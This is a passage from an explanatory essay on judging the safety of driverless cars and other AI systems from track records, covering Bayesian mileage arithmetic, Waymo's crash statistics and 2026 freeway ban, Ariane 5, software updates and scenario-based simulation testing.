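To draw conclusions about deaths from these outcomes, we have to assume that the fleet's injury crashes are fatal about as often as human drivers' are. They might not be, because software gets into a different mix of crashes. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than its human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. This mix may well be less deadly, since many rear-end crashes happen at low speed.

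A record of minor crashes could also understate the risk of fatal ones. A fault that makes a car fail to detect a stationary lorry once in 100 million miles might kill someone without causing any minor crashes first. Airbag deployments are an incomplete measure for a different reason, because a car can kill a pedestrian without setting off an airbag. Inferring the risk of death from less serious crashes is safer when several outcome measures agree and the fleet does at least as well on severe crashes as on mild ones.

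### Adding earlier evidence

An authority usually knows something about a system before it drives alone. Engineers may have tested it in simulation, or checked a simple backup system that stops the car when the main software fails. Bayesian inference combines such evidence with the road record. The assessor expresses a prior belief as probabilities and updates them as the system drives more miles.

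The standard method requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. Assessors often choose a mathematically convenient distribution instead. When the record contains few or no failures, that arbitrary choice can determine the result.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this problem with **conservative Bayesian inference**. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the fleet is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. They then use the prior distribution that fits this belief and gives the least favourable conclusion.

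For a clean record, the worst case puts the remaining 10% on fleets that are only just more dangerous than the average driver, because those are the unsafe fleets that testing is least likely to expose. If θ is the prior confidence that the fleet meets its goal, ε is the goal and p is the human rate, the probability that the fleet is safe enough after n clean miles is at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

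If 900 of 1,000 fleets meet the goal and the other 100 are barely worse than human drivers, then after 69 million miles each, about 893 of the good fleets and 47 of the bad ones will still have no deaths. A fleet with a clean record therefore has an 893/940, or 95%, chance of being good. The prior evidence reduces the requirement from 275 million miles to 69 million.

If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, 100 of the fleets are good and 900 are bad. Reaching 95% confidence now takes 476 million miles, after which about 95 good fleets and five bad ones have clean records. An assessor with weak prior evidence can therefore need more miles than the 3/n rule requires.

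Deaths greatly increase the mileage a fleet needs under this method. Zhao and colleagues consider how many miles a fleet with 43 deaths would need to show that its death rate is 20% below the human rate. The classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles, but theirs requires 79 billion, even starting with 90% confidence that the fleet is 100 times safer than human drivers. A fleet that safe would almost never have 43 deaths in 5 billion miles, so the deaths are strong evidence against that initial belief.

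The method also applies when a fleet moves to a new city. After 69 million clean miles in the first city, the fleet needs another 19 million in the second if the assessor is 99% sure it will be no less safe there, or 170 million if the assessor is only 80% sure.

An assessor would probably struggle to justify 90% confidence in such an ambitious goal. One way would be to look at earlier systems built by the same methods. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for this. If all n earlier systems met their goals, and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, the expected chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row, each with a record long enough to confirm it, and no developer of driverless cars has that kind of history.

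### The limit for very reliable software

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about software whose failure could destroy an aircraft. Civil aviation required such failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 airliners would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. The chance of getting through a further t hours is

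t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. For the same chance of a billion more clean hours, the observer would first have to see a billion, which would take one car about 114,000 years. A hundred thousand copies running at once could accumulate those hours in 14 months, but the hours would count only if the copies met the full range of conditions the software would face in service.

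Fixing faults as they appear doesn't remove the limit. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from one command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, and those that remain are harder to find and each matter less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

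Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the limit on what anyone can prove depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. They said their earlier paper had not set a fixed numerical limit, though people had quoted it as if it had. Cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt about those tests is whether the simulator is accurate.

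### From 1.3 million miles to 271 million

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google had 55 self-driving cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles with people ready to take over. The report's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars was larger than any that existed. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million through the end of March, so the fleet covered about 50 million in three months. At that rate, it takes about six weeks to cover the distance the imaginary fleet would have driven in a year. The 2016 arithmetic is still correct, but fleets are now far larger than those in its examples. But Waymo drove these miles after it had permission to operate, so they don't refute the conclusion about testing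 before release.

Waymo's September 2026 update compares its record with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

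The count covers every crash in which the Waymo car made contact, whoever was at fault. In a post about the update, Waymo (2026) also reported 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

These differences are far too large to be luck. The percentages imply that Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death where average drivers would have had about 58. With three events, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate of such crashes is about 0.029 per million miles, around a seventh of the human rate. The reduction in injury crashes has also been stable. Over its first 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo had 80% fewer than the human benchmark, according to a study summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

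Results for single cities need more careful interpretation. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, average drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, so having none is strong evidence of a lower crash rate. In Atlanta, average drivers would have had about two, and a fleet no safer than those drivers would still have a 15% chance of having none.

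### An independent study by the insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, then removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes. Because human crash records mostly come from police reports, they also judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, they judged that only 22% would probably have been reported.

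Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of them, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the resulting rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Injury crashes were 81% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which is very close to Waymo's own figure. The results for individual cities agree less well:

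| Area | IIHS, police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo, injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |

The Austin result is weak evidence either way. Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024, and IIHS warns that the sample was relatively small. If a fleet had four crashes over a distance in which average drivers would also have had four, the 95% confidence interval for its crash rate would run from about a quarter of the human rate to two and a half times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its figures there now look similar to those elsewhere.

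The San Francisco results are harder to explain by chance. The two columns measure different things, and Waymo may be better at avoiding injuries there than minor vehicle damage. The choice of human benchmark probably also matters.

### Choosing the human benchmark

Human crash rates vary widely by location. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Its researchers use crash and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) matches vehicle types, road types and locations in a similar way. The weighting is reasonable because dense districts have more crashes, but if the model behind it is wrong, it inflates the human benchmark and makes Waymo look safer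 by comparison.

Waymo also raises the human injury rate because the regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, and those reductions are just as large, so the main result does not depend on the correction.

Some differences remain. The mileage data give only annual averages, so the benchmark can't be matched to the hours at which Waymo drives. Robotaxis sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, although that would not affect how often airbags deploy. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. That matters little if a licence covers only such roads, but a great deal if it covers others.

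The average driver may also be too easy a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, as well as people in old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo worked on with the insurer Swiss Re, partly addresses the age of the cars. Waymo reports that its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers is harder because nobody records how many miles they drive.

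The IIHS study's analysis is independent, but it relies on Waymo for the mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the distance they drive, and Waymo is the only company studied that publishes its driverless miles. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a failure rate for the others. If only companies with good records publish their mileage, the public will also get too favourable an impression of the industry. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage but cannot show whether a company's vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers do.

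An authority that licenses a system on its track record should make it a condition of the licence that the operator report both crashes and miles, broken down by place and software version. The authority should also be able to check the reported mileage against the cars' logs.

### Whether deaths can be compared

At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo reports three crashes with a serious injury or death, not counting any for which it has not yet obtained the police report, and doesn't say how many were fatal. The published figures are therefore consistent with anything from no fatal crashes to about as many deaths as human drivers would cause. Even with no deaths, the record would be about 4 million miles short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The fleet now drives about 4 million miles a week.

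Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers in the areas where it operates. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, because it covers freeways, rural roads and motorcyclists.

With numbers this small, one ambiguous case can change the result. In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count that ignores fault would include his death, although the Waymo may have had no chance to avoid it. Leaving out such deaths for Waymo but not for human drivers would bias the comparison, so an authority should set the rule for counting them before it sees the cases.

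Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people per mile on these streets than human drivers do, although deaths alone can't yet prove it. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so each Waymo injury crash would have to be between five and six times as likely to kill someone for the death rates to be equal. The larger reduction in serious crashes makes that unlikely.

### Getting permission before there is a record

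A developer can't build a driverless record until it has permission to drive without a person at the wheel. Test miles with a safety driver are less useful than they seem, because the driver prevents many of the crashes that the record should count. Engineers can replay each intervention in simulation to estimate what would have happened, but the estimate depends on how accurate the simulation is. Waymo decides whether a version is ready using a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, and uses crash statistics as a check afterwards.

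An authority that can't establish that a system will be safe for a billion miles may still be confident about the next 100,000. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how far such confidence extends. After each period without an accident, the authority can allow a somewhat longer one, setting the size of the fleet to keep the risk in each period below an agreed level. California's minimum test mileages are a cruder form of the same idea.

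A clean record gives less assurance about the coming year when a fleet is expanding quickly. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that drives the same distance every year has a 90% chance of a clean tenth year after nine clean ones. But if the fleet doubles its mileage every year, each year's driving roughly equals all its earlier driving, so its chance of a clean year stays near 50% however long its record. Bishop and colleagues, using conservative Bayesian inference, also find that confidence falls faster when a fleet grows. A licence could therefore limit how quickly a fleet grows as well as where it drives.

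Delay can also do harm. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Kalra as calling the wait for flawless cars "the perfect being the enemy of the good". Kalra and David Groves (2017) modelled American road deaths under different rules for when driverless cars could go on sale. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, allowing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years, and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

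The argument is strong if the authority knows that the cars are 10% safer. But proving a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles, by the formula in *Driving to Safety*. Waymo would need about 250 years to drive that far at its pace in the second quarter of 2026. An authority that adopted the 10% rule would have to rely on injury data, simulations and its own judgement, and it could easily approve a system that was 10% worse.

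The public would suffer from that mistake. Pedestrians and other drivers don't choose to take part in the trial, whereas the developer gains revenue and experience from it. The people who die in the early years are also different from those whom better cars save later. Defenders of early deployment can reply that the public already faces risk from drunk and careless drivers without being asked for its consent. This is a fair point when the new system is probably safer, but it doesn't justify exposing people to a system we know little about.

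Kalra and Paddock proposed pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, government and consumers would share liability. An authority could instead make the developer compensate anyone its system injures during the trial, regardless of fault, so that the company that gains from early deployment pays for more of the harm. Littlewood and Strigini write that setting a lower safety requirement at first is a social and political decision about acceptable risk. An authority that does this should say so and publish the failure rate it will accept.

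## When a record no longer applies

A track record describes one system doing one job in one mix of conditions, so it can stop applying when the developer changes the system, the system moves somewhere new, or people start relying on it for something else. The usual mileage calculations for autonomous cars assume that neither the car nor its use changes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, Lorenzo Strigini accepts that this assumption is normally wrong but still finds the calculations useful, because a safety claim that fails even under such a generous assumption is certainly too optimistic.

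### How an average hides a weak spot

A fleet's total failure rate λ is the sum of each condition's share of the miles (w) times the failure rate in that condition:

λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + …

Take an invented fleet that drives 1% of its miles through roadworks, where it has 1 serious crash per million miles. Everywhere else it has 0.01. The total is

λ = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so this fleet would look about ten times as safe as human drivers. But its rate of serious crashes is a hundred times higher in roadworks than elsewhere, and half of those crashes happen there.

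An assessor could find the weak spot by splitting the record by condition, if there were enough miles. Only 2.7 million of the fleet's 271 million miles would be through roadworks. The fleet would have a 7% chance of driving those miles without a serious crash, and even then the 95% upper bound would be 1.1 serious crashes per million miles. Splitting the record further leaves fewer miles in each part, and with a hundred parts, a few will look bad by chance. It is better to list the worrying conditions before looking at the data, and to directly test those too rare to measure on the road.

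The total rate also depends on the mix of driving conditions. If the company wins a contract that puts a fifth of its miles through roadworks, its rate rises to 0.208, about the same as the human benchmark, although the software hasn't changed. Conversely, if an update makes the cars 50% more dangerous in every condition while expansion into quiet suburbs cuts the share of roadworks to 0.2%, the total falls to 0.018 and the cars appear safer. An authority can avoid these errors by comparing versions condition by condition, or by recalculating both totals with the same share of miles in each condition.

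A single decision can greatly change the mix of conditions in which a deployed system operates. In November 2025, California extended Waymo's permitted area in the north from the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose to the entire Bay Area and Sacramento. In Southern California, the permitted area grew from mainly the city of Los Angeles to nearly the whole region, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

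### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

That same month Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways. On 11 April 2026 one of its driverless cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway roadworks. Five similar events followed on 19 April, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. By the end of May there had been 13 incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area, according to Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026). A passenger quoted in Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) described a car driving through cones and away from the police.

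Waymo paused freeway rides and in June recalled all 3,871 cars with its fifth-generation driving system. (Such a recall is a formal notice of a defect, which the company can often fix with a software update.) According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software may have failed to recognise the roadworks or wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists Waymo's five earlier recalls, which concerned floods, stopped school buses, gates and chains, utility poles and towed vehicles. Most of these situations are rare enough to have little effect on a total crash rate.

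Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and gradually returned to freeways from late July. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic, and drove briefly on the shoulder before they blocked it.

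On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles amended Waymo's permit to ban it from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways. The department called this driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered roadworks where people were working. The ban stays until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that the department has given no timetable and wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

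Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere on the same day, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On 20 November it announced two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had fixed before filing the notice. The other was for a fault involving closed freeway lanes. At the end of November Waymo still had no permanent fix for it and was keeping its cars off freeways.

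The ban is compatible with Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, though some coverage treated the two as contradictory, because Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways. Counting freeway crashes would not have revealed the problem either, since Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the eleven autumn incidents. The DMV acted on dangerous behaviour before it hurt anyone. An authority that wants to do the same must require reports of such behaviour as well as crashes.

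The episode does not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous on freeways than human drivers, who also stray into closed lanes. Waymo called the incidents "largely isolated", but we can't check this without knowing how many closures its cars passed correctly. Eleven failures would be about one in 9,000 if the cars encountered 100,000 closures, but about one in 90 if they encountered 1,000. We also can't tell whether the June update reduced the failure rate, because Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn than in the spring.

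The DMV had good reason to act without these figures. A car that enters roadworks at speed could kill several workers, and Waymo had already tried one fix. The ban also disrupted relatively little service, because it applied only where the evidence was bad. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*).

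### What old conditions cannot reveal

The DMV could have learned little about freeway closures from more street driving. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this point. Suppose two models are identical except that one ignores a particular input and the other gives it a large weight. If that input is always zero during testing, the weight has no effect, so the models give the same answer in every test and no statistic calculated from those answers can tell them apart. If the input is sometimes 1 after deployment, the second model makes mistakes that the first does not.

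Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifying a model against this kind of failure requires looking at how it reaches its decisions. Their proof builds a single bad case, as they acknowledge, so it doesn't show how often real models have such a hidden weakness. When the new conditions are known in advance, a simpler remedy is for an authority to test the system in them before extending the licence. California's rules are consistent with this approach, since the state's DMV has a separate application for amending the operational parameters of a deployment permit.

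When nobody can list the new conditions, the system needs to detect that its inputs have become unfamiliar. Shakhovska and colleagues built a monitor that does this without needing the correct answers. When they used it to withhold doubtful predictions, errors fell by 28%. A document classifier can easily withhold an answer, but a car moving at 65 miles per hour has to act even when its prediction is doubtful.

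### Ariane 5 and the "proven in use" argument

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its main engine ignited. Its navigation units ran software that had worked well on the smaller Ariane 4. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to one of the software's routines, which Ariane 5 did not need.

The routine aligned the navigation unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly after a last-moment stop. One step converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which could not exceed 32,767. The engineers had left this step unprotected, partly to save computing time, because an Ariane 4 could not reach that limit so early in its flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times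 as fast. The number exceeded the limit, the unit shut down, and the main computer read its error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The software did what it had done on every Ariane 4, but it was now running on an Ariane 5. More successful Ariane 4 launches would not have exposed the fault. Nobody ran a ground test with a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory, which would have exposed it. A company can make a similar mistake if it relies on a language model's record after giving the model new instructions or access to a payment system, even if the weights are the same.

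Engineering standards guard against this by limiting when a record counts. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows engineers to rely on a component's history if it is "proven in use". The component must have a restricted and clearly specified function, and documents must show that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely. Its earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or close enough. If they differ, the engineers must show by analysis and testing that the component will still be safe.

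ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, also sets an amount of exposure, which for the most safety-critical parts is 1.2 billion hours of operation without an incident that could have endangered anyone. That is enough to show with 70% confidence that the rate is below one incident per billion hours; 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours. A mass-produced part can feasibly meet the requirement, since three million cars driven 400 hours a year each would reach 1.2 billion hours in one year. The manufacturer must also analyse any changes made to the part since it accumulated those hours.

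A general-purpose language model fails the first condition of IEC 61508 because nobody can write down everything it is supposed to do. A model that only flags suspicious shadows on chest scans might meet it if the scanners and patients stay much the same.

### How much a new version inherits

A software update can introduce a fault as well as fix one. Waymo's school-bus recall covers software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). This suggests the August release introduced the problem, so the miles driven before it were no evidence that the cars would stay stopped for school buses afterwards.

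But discarding the whole record after each update would be too strict, because most of the system's behaviour usually stays the same. It would also discourage developers from fixing faults. The difficulty is deciding how much of the old record to keep.

Developers normally begin with regression testing, which means rerunning old tests on the new version to see whether anything has broken. This is good at catching the return of a known fault but gives weaker evidence about new faults, because engineers wrote the tests before those faults existed.

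Replaying a large random sample of past cases gives a firmer answer. Suppose an AI system that screens scans makes 20 dangerous errors per million. The developer runs 100,000 old scans through the old and new versions, which disagree on 2,000. Radiologists need to check only those 2,000, since the new version cannot have added an error where the two agree. If they find no new dangerous error, the 3/n rule puts the 95% upper bound on added errors at 30 per million. That is more than the old version's error rate, so the new version could still make more than twice as many dangerous errors. If a million scans also turned up no new dangerous error, the bound would fall to 3 per million, but radiologists would have to check about 20,000 disagreements.

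The method works only on scans that the developer did not use to train the new version. It also suits systems whose decisions don't affect what happens next. If a new driving system brakes earlier than the old one, the drivers behind it will react differently, and the recording won't include those reactions. Replaying old drives therefore requires a simulator that predicts other people's behaviour.

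Another approach starts from the assessor's confidence in the update. Suppose they are 95% sure that the old version met its safety target, and 99% sure that the new version is no worse. The new version can miss the target only if one of those beliefs is wrong, so the chance of a miss is at most 5% + 1%. The assessor can therefore be at least 94% confident in the new version before it has been used. After ten such updates without fresh evidence, this minimum falls to 85%, and after 45 it falls to 50%. A developer that updates every week would reach 50% within a year.

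New exposure can restore the lost confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference can treat an update much like a move to a new city. Strigini and colleagues have extended their methods to changes in a car or its use, but Strigini reports that strong claims remain hard to prove. Confidence in each update also needs a justification. An engineer who has changed one speed limit in a table may reasonably be 99% sure that nothing else has got worse. That confidence is much harder to justify after retraining a neural network, because the same weights affect behaviour in many situations.

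Current AI versions are rarely in use long enough to establish their own record on rare harms. A version that lasted eleven weeks, as the school-bus fault did, would cover 44 million miles at Waymo's mid-2026 pace of about 4 million miles a week. At Waymo's usual rate it would have about 29 injury crashes, compared with about 166 for human drivers, so it could establish a good injury record of its own. But it would be far short of the 275 million miles without a death needed to show that it matches the human death rate. Developers also often replace leading language models within months. An authority can measure a busy model's rate of common errors within days, but for rare disasters it will nearly always rely on evidence from earlier versions.

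After every substantial update, an authority could ask for new data on common failures and a written argument that the old evidence on rare failures still applies. That argument should get harder to make as more of the system changes.

### When people rely on it differently

A record can also stop applying while the system and its surroundings stay the same. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft discharge instructions, and one draft in 200 contains a dangerous mistake. Doctors read every draft and catch 95% of these mistakes, so only one patient in 4,000 gets bad instructions. Because this record is good, the hospital stops asking doctors to check the drafts. Now one patient in 200 gets bad instructions, 20 times as many as before.

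The change may be less obvious if the rule stays in place but the doctors get used to good drafts and read them less carefully. If they catch only 70% of the mistakes, about one patient in 670 gets bad instructions, and the model's good record has helped make its use more dangerous. To detect this, the hospital would have to log the doctors' corrections and occasionally plant a mistake to see whether they notice it.

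Remote staff can help Waymo's driverless cars when they have trouble, as Sataua reports. If a company doubled the number of cars per remote worker, its old crash record would come from a better-staffed service than the one it now runs. The licence should therefore state how much human help the system had during the period its crash record covers, and the operator should have to report any reduction in that help.

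### The same fault in every copy

Copies of a system accumulate exposure quickly, but they often encounter the same situation. Five of the six Phoenix incidents in April happened on one day, and three cars entered the Burlingame closure. For this kind of failure, an authority should count the different closures encountered as well as the miles driven.

Shared faults also change how harm is spread. Suppose a thousand water treatment works each have a human operator with a 1% chance of not knowing how to respond to a certain alarm. If a regional power cut sets off the alarm everywhere, about ten operators will respond wrongly, and neighbouring works may be able to help. If copies of one model with the same 1% chance run all the works, there is a 1% chance that every copy will respond wrongly, and otherwise none will. The expected number of failures is ten either way, but a region can cope with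 ten contaminated supplies much more easily than with a thousand.

A copy of a model makes a poor backup because it tends to make the same mistakes as the original. If two independent systems each miss one emergency in 1,000, both will miss the same one only once in a million, but two copies that see the same data could both miss one in 1,000. On Ariane 5's first flight, the backup navigation unit ran the same software as the main unit and failed a fraction of a second before it. A model from another developer is a better check, though the two may still share mistakes if they learned from much of the same data.

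Faults are easier to correct when every car runs a copy of the same system. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not safely cross. Waymo changed how its cars operated that same day, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and the resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles. No authority could retrain that many human drivers in a day. But an update that reaches every car at once can put a new fault in every car, so it is safer to try it on a small part of the fleet first.

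Suspending an AI system's licence takes every copy of it out of service at the same time. Waymo could stop using freeways in five markets in a day because its cars could take other roads. A hospital that had replaced its night staff with one AI system would have no such alternative, and its regulator might hesitate to suspend the system even if it believed the system was dangerous. Before granting a licence for that kind of work, the authority should make sure someone else can take over.

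## Scenario tests, simulation and safety cases for driving systems

A driving system may cover millions of miles before it meets a particular danger, and someone could be hurt if it responds badly. **Scenario-based testing** puts the system in chosen situations and checks its response, much as a flight instructor simulates an engine failure to test a pilot.

### From a scope to a set of tests

Testers start with the scope of the licence. A licence for city streets up to 30 mph calls for scenarios with pedestrians, cyclists, junctions and roadworks, but not freeway merges. Testers collect candidate scenarios from crash records, traffic law, recordings of ordinary driving and engineers' analysis of what could go wrong.

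*Scenarios for development, test and validation of automated vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". A logical scenario gives a range for each relevant parameter, such as a car speed of 10 to 30 mph. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so that a car or simulator can run it.

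A scenario described in one sentence can therefore produce a million tests if it has six parameters with ten values each. At ten seconds a run, a thousand simulators would finish them in under three hours, whereas a test track that managed one run every ten minutes would need 19 years. Testers usually cover the whole range in simulation and repeat a selection on a track, with real brakes and a dummy pedestrian. They use public roads mainly to see how the system handles ordinary traffic, because staging dangerous situations there would put people at risk.

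### A pedestrian behind a van

Suppose the car needs half a second to detect the pedestrian and start braking, and then slows at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. From speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, it stops in

d = vt + v²/2a

| Approach speed | Distance needed to stop | Pedestrian appears 12 m ahead | Pedestrian appears 6 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
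| 20 mph | 9.5 m | Stops 2.5 m short | Hits at about 17 mph |
| 30 mph | 17.9 m | Hits at about 22 mph | Hits at 30 mph |

The car should fail the test if a careful, attentive driver would have avoided the collision or made it less severe. A collision alone isn't enough to fail it, because at 6 metres a car doing 20 mph hits the pedestrian even if it reacts perfectly. A careful driver might slow to 20 mph before reaching the van, because it hides the pavement. A car that arrives at 30 mph and then brakes perfectly was still going too fast on the approach, so the test has to cover the approach as well as the emergency.

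Testers also need runs in which the pedestrian stays on the pavement. Otherwise a car might pass the tests even though it brakes hard beside every parked van and gets hit from behind.

Sifakis reports that AI driving agents can fail easier versions of scenarios they have passed. It is therefore risky to find the boundary between passing and failing and assume that everything on the easier side is safe, so some runs should go to cases that look too easy to need testing. An authority should also choose fresh values for each assessment and keep some scenarios secret, since a developer that knows the exact tests can tune its system to pass them.

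### Making rare events common

A scenario test shows whether the car copes with a danger, but not how often that danger leads to a crash. We also need to know how common the danger is to calculate a failure rate. A simulator could reproduce ordinary traffic, but most of the simulated miles would be as uneventful as real ones. **Importance sampling** makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator, then corrects the estimated crash rate to account for the change.

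Let f(x) be the probability of situation x on the road and g(x) its probability in the simulator. Let I(x) be 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. After N simulated runs, the estimated chance of a crash on the road is

p ≈ (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

The weight is f/g. If a situation is 1,000 times as common in the simulator as on the road, each simulated crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

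Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one of every 100,000 passes of a parked van, and the car hits one in 50 of them, so there is one collision in 5 million passes. If the testers make a pedestrian step out in half the simulated passes, each collision gets a weight of (1/100,000)/(1/2), or 1/50,000. In 10,000 runs there would be about 5,000 pedestrians and 100 collisions, so the estimated collision rate would be 100 × (1/50,000)/10,000, or one in 5 million. Ordinary simulation would need 500 million passes to produce 100 collisions.

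The correction is only accurate if f, the assumed frequency of events on real roads, is accurate. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the testers assumed, the true collision rate is twice the estimate, however many runs they do. The method can also miss a danger that g, the simulator's distribution, makes too rare. If the car fails only when a child follows an adult out, and the simulator almost never produces that situation, the estimate will look low and stable until one such run occurs and receives a very large weight.

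Whole drives are harder to weight than single pedestrians because dozens of vehicles make new decisions every second, and multiplying the weights for all of them makes the result very unstable. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023), simulated vehicles drive normally most of the time and behave dangerously only at critical moments. A neural network trained on data with the uneventful moments removed learned which manoeuvres they should make. The researchers then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while feeding it simulated traffic. Their method evaluated the car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic.

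A speed-up that large would cut 275 million miles of driving to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But the estimate still depends on a model of how often, and in what ways, people drive dangerously.

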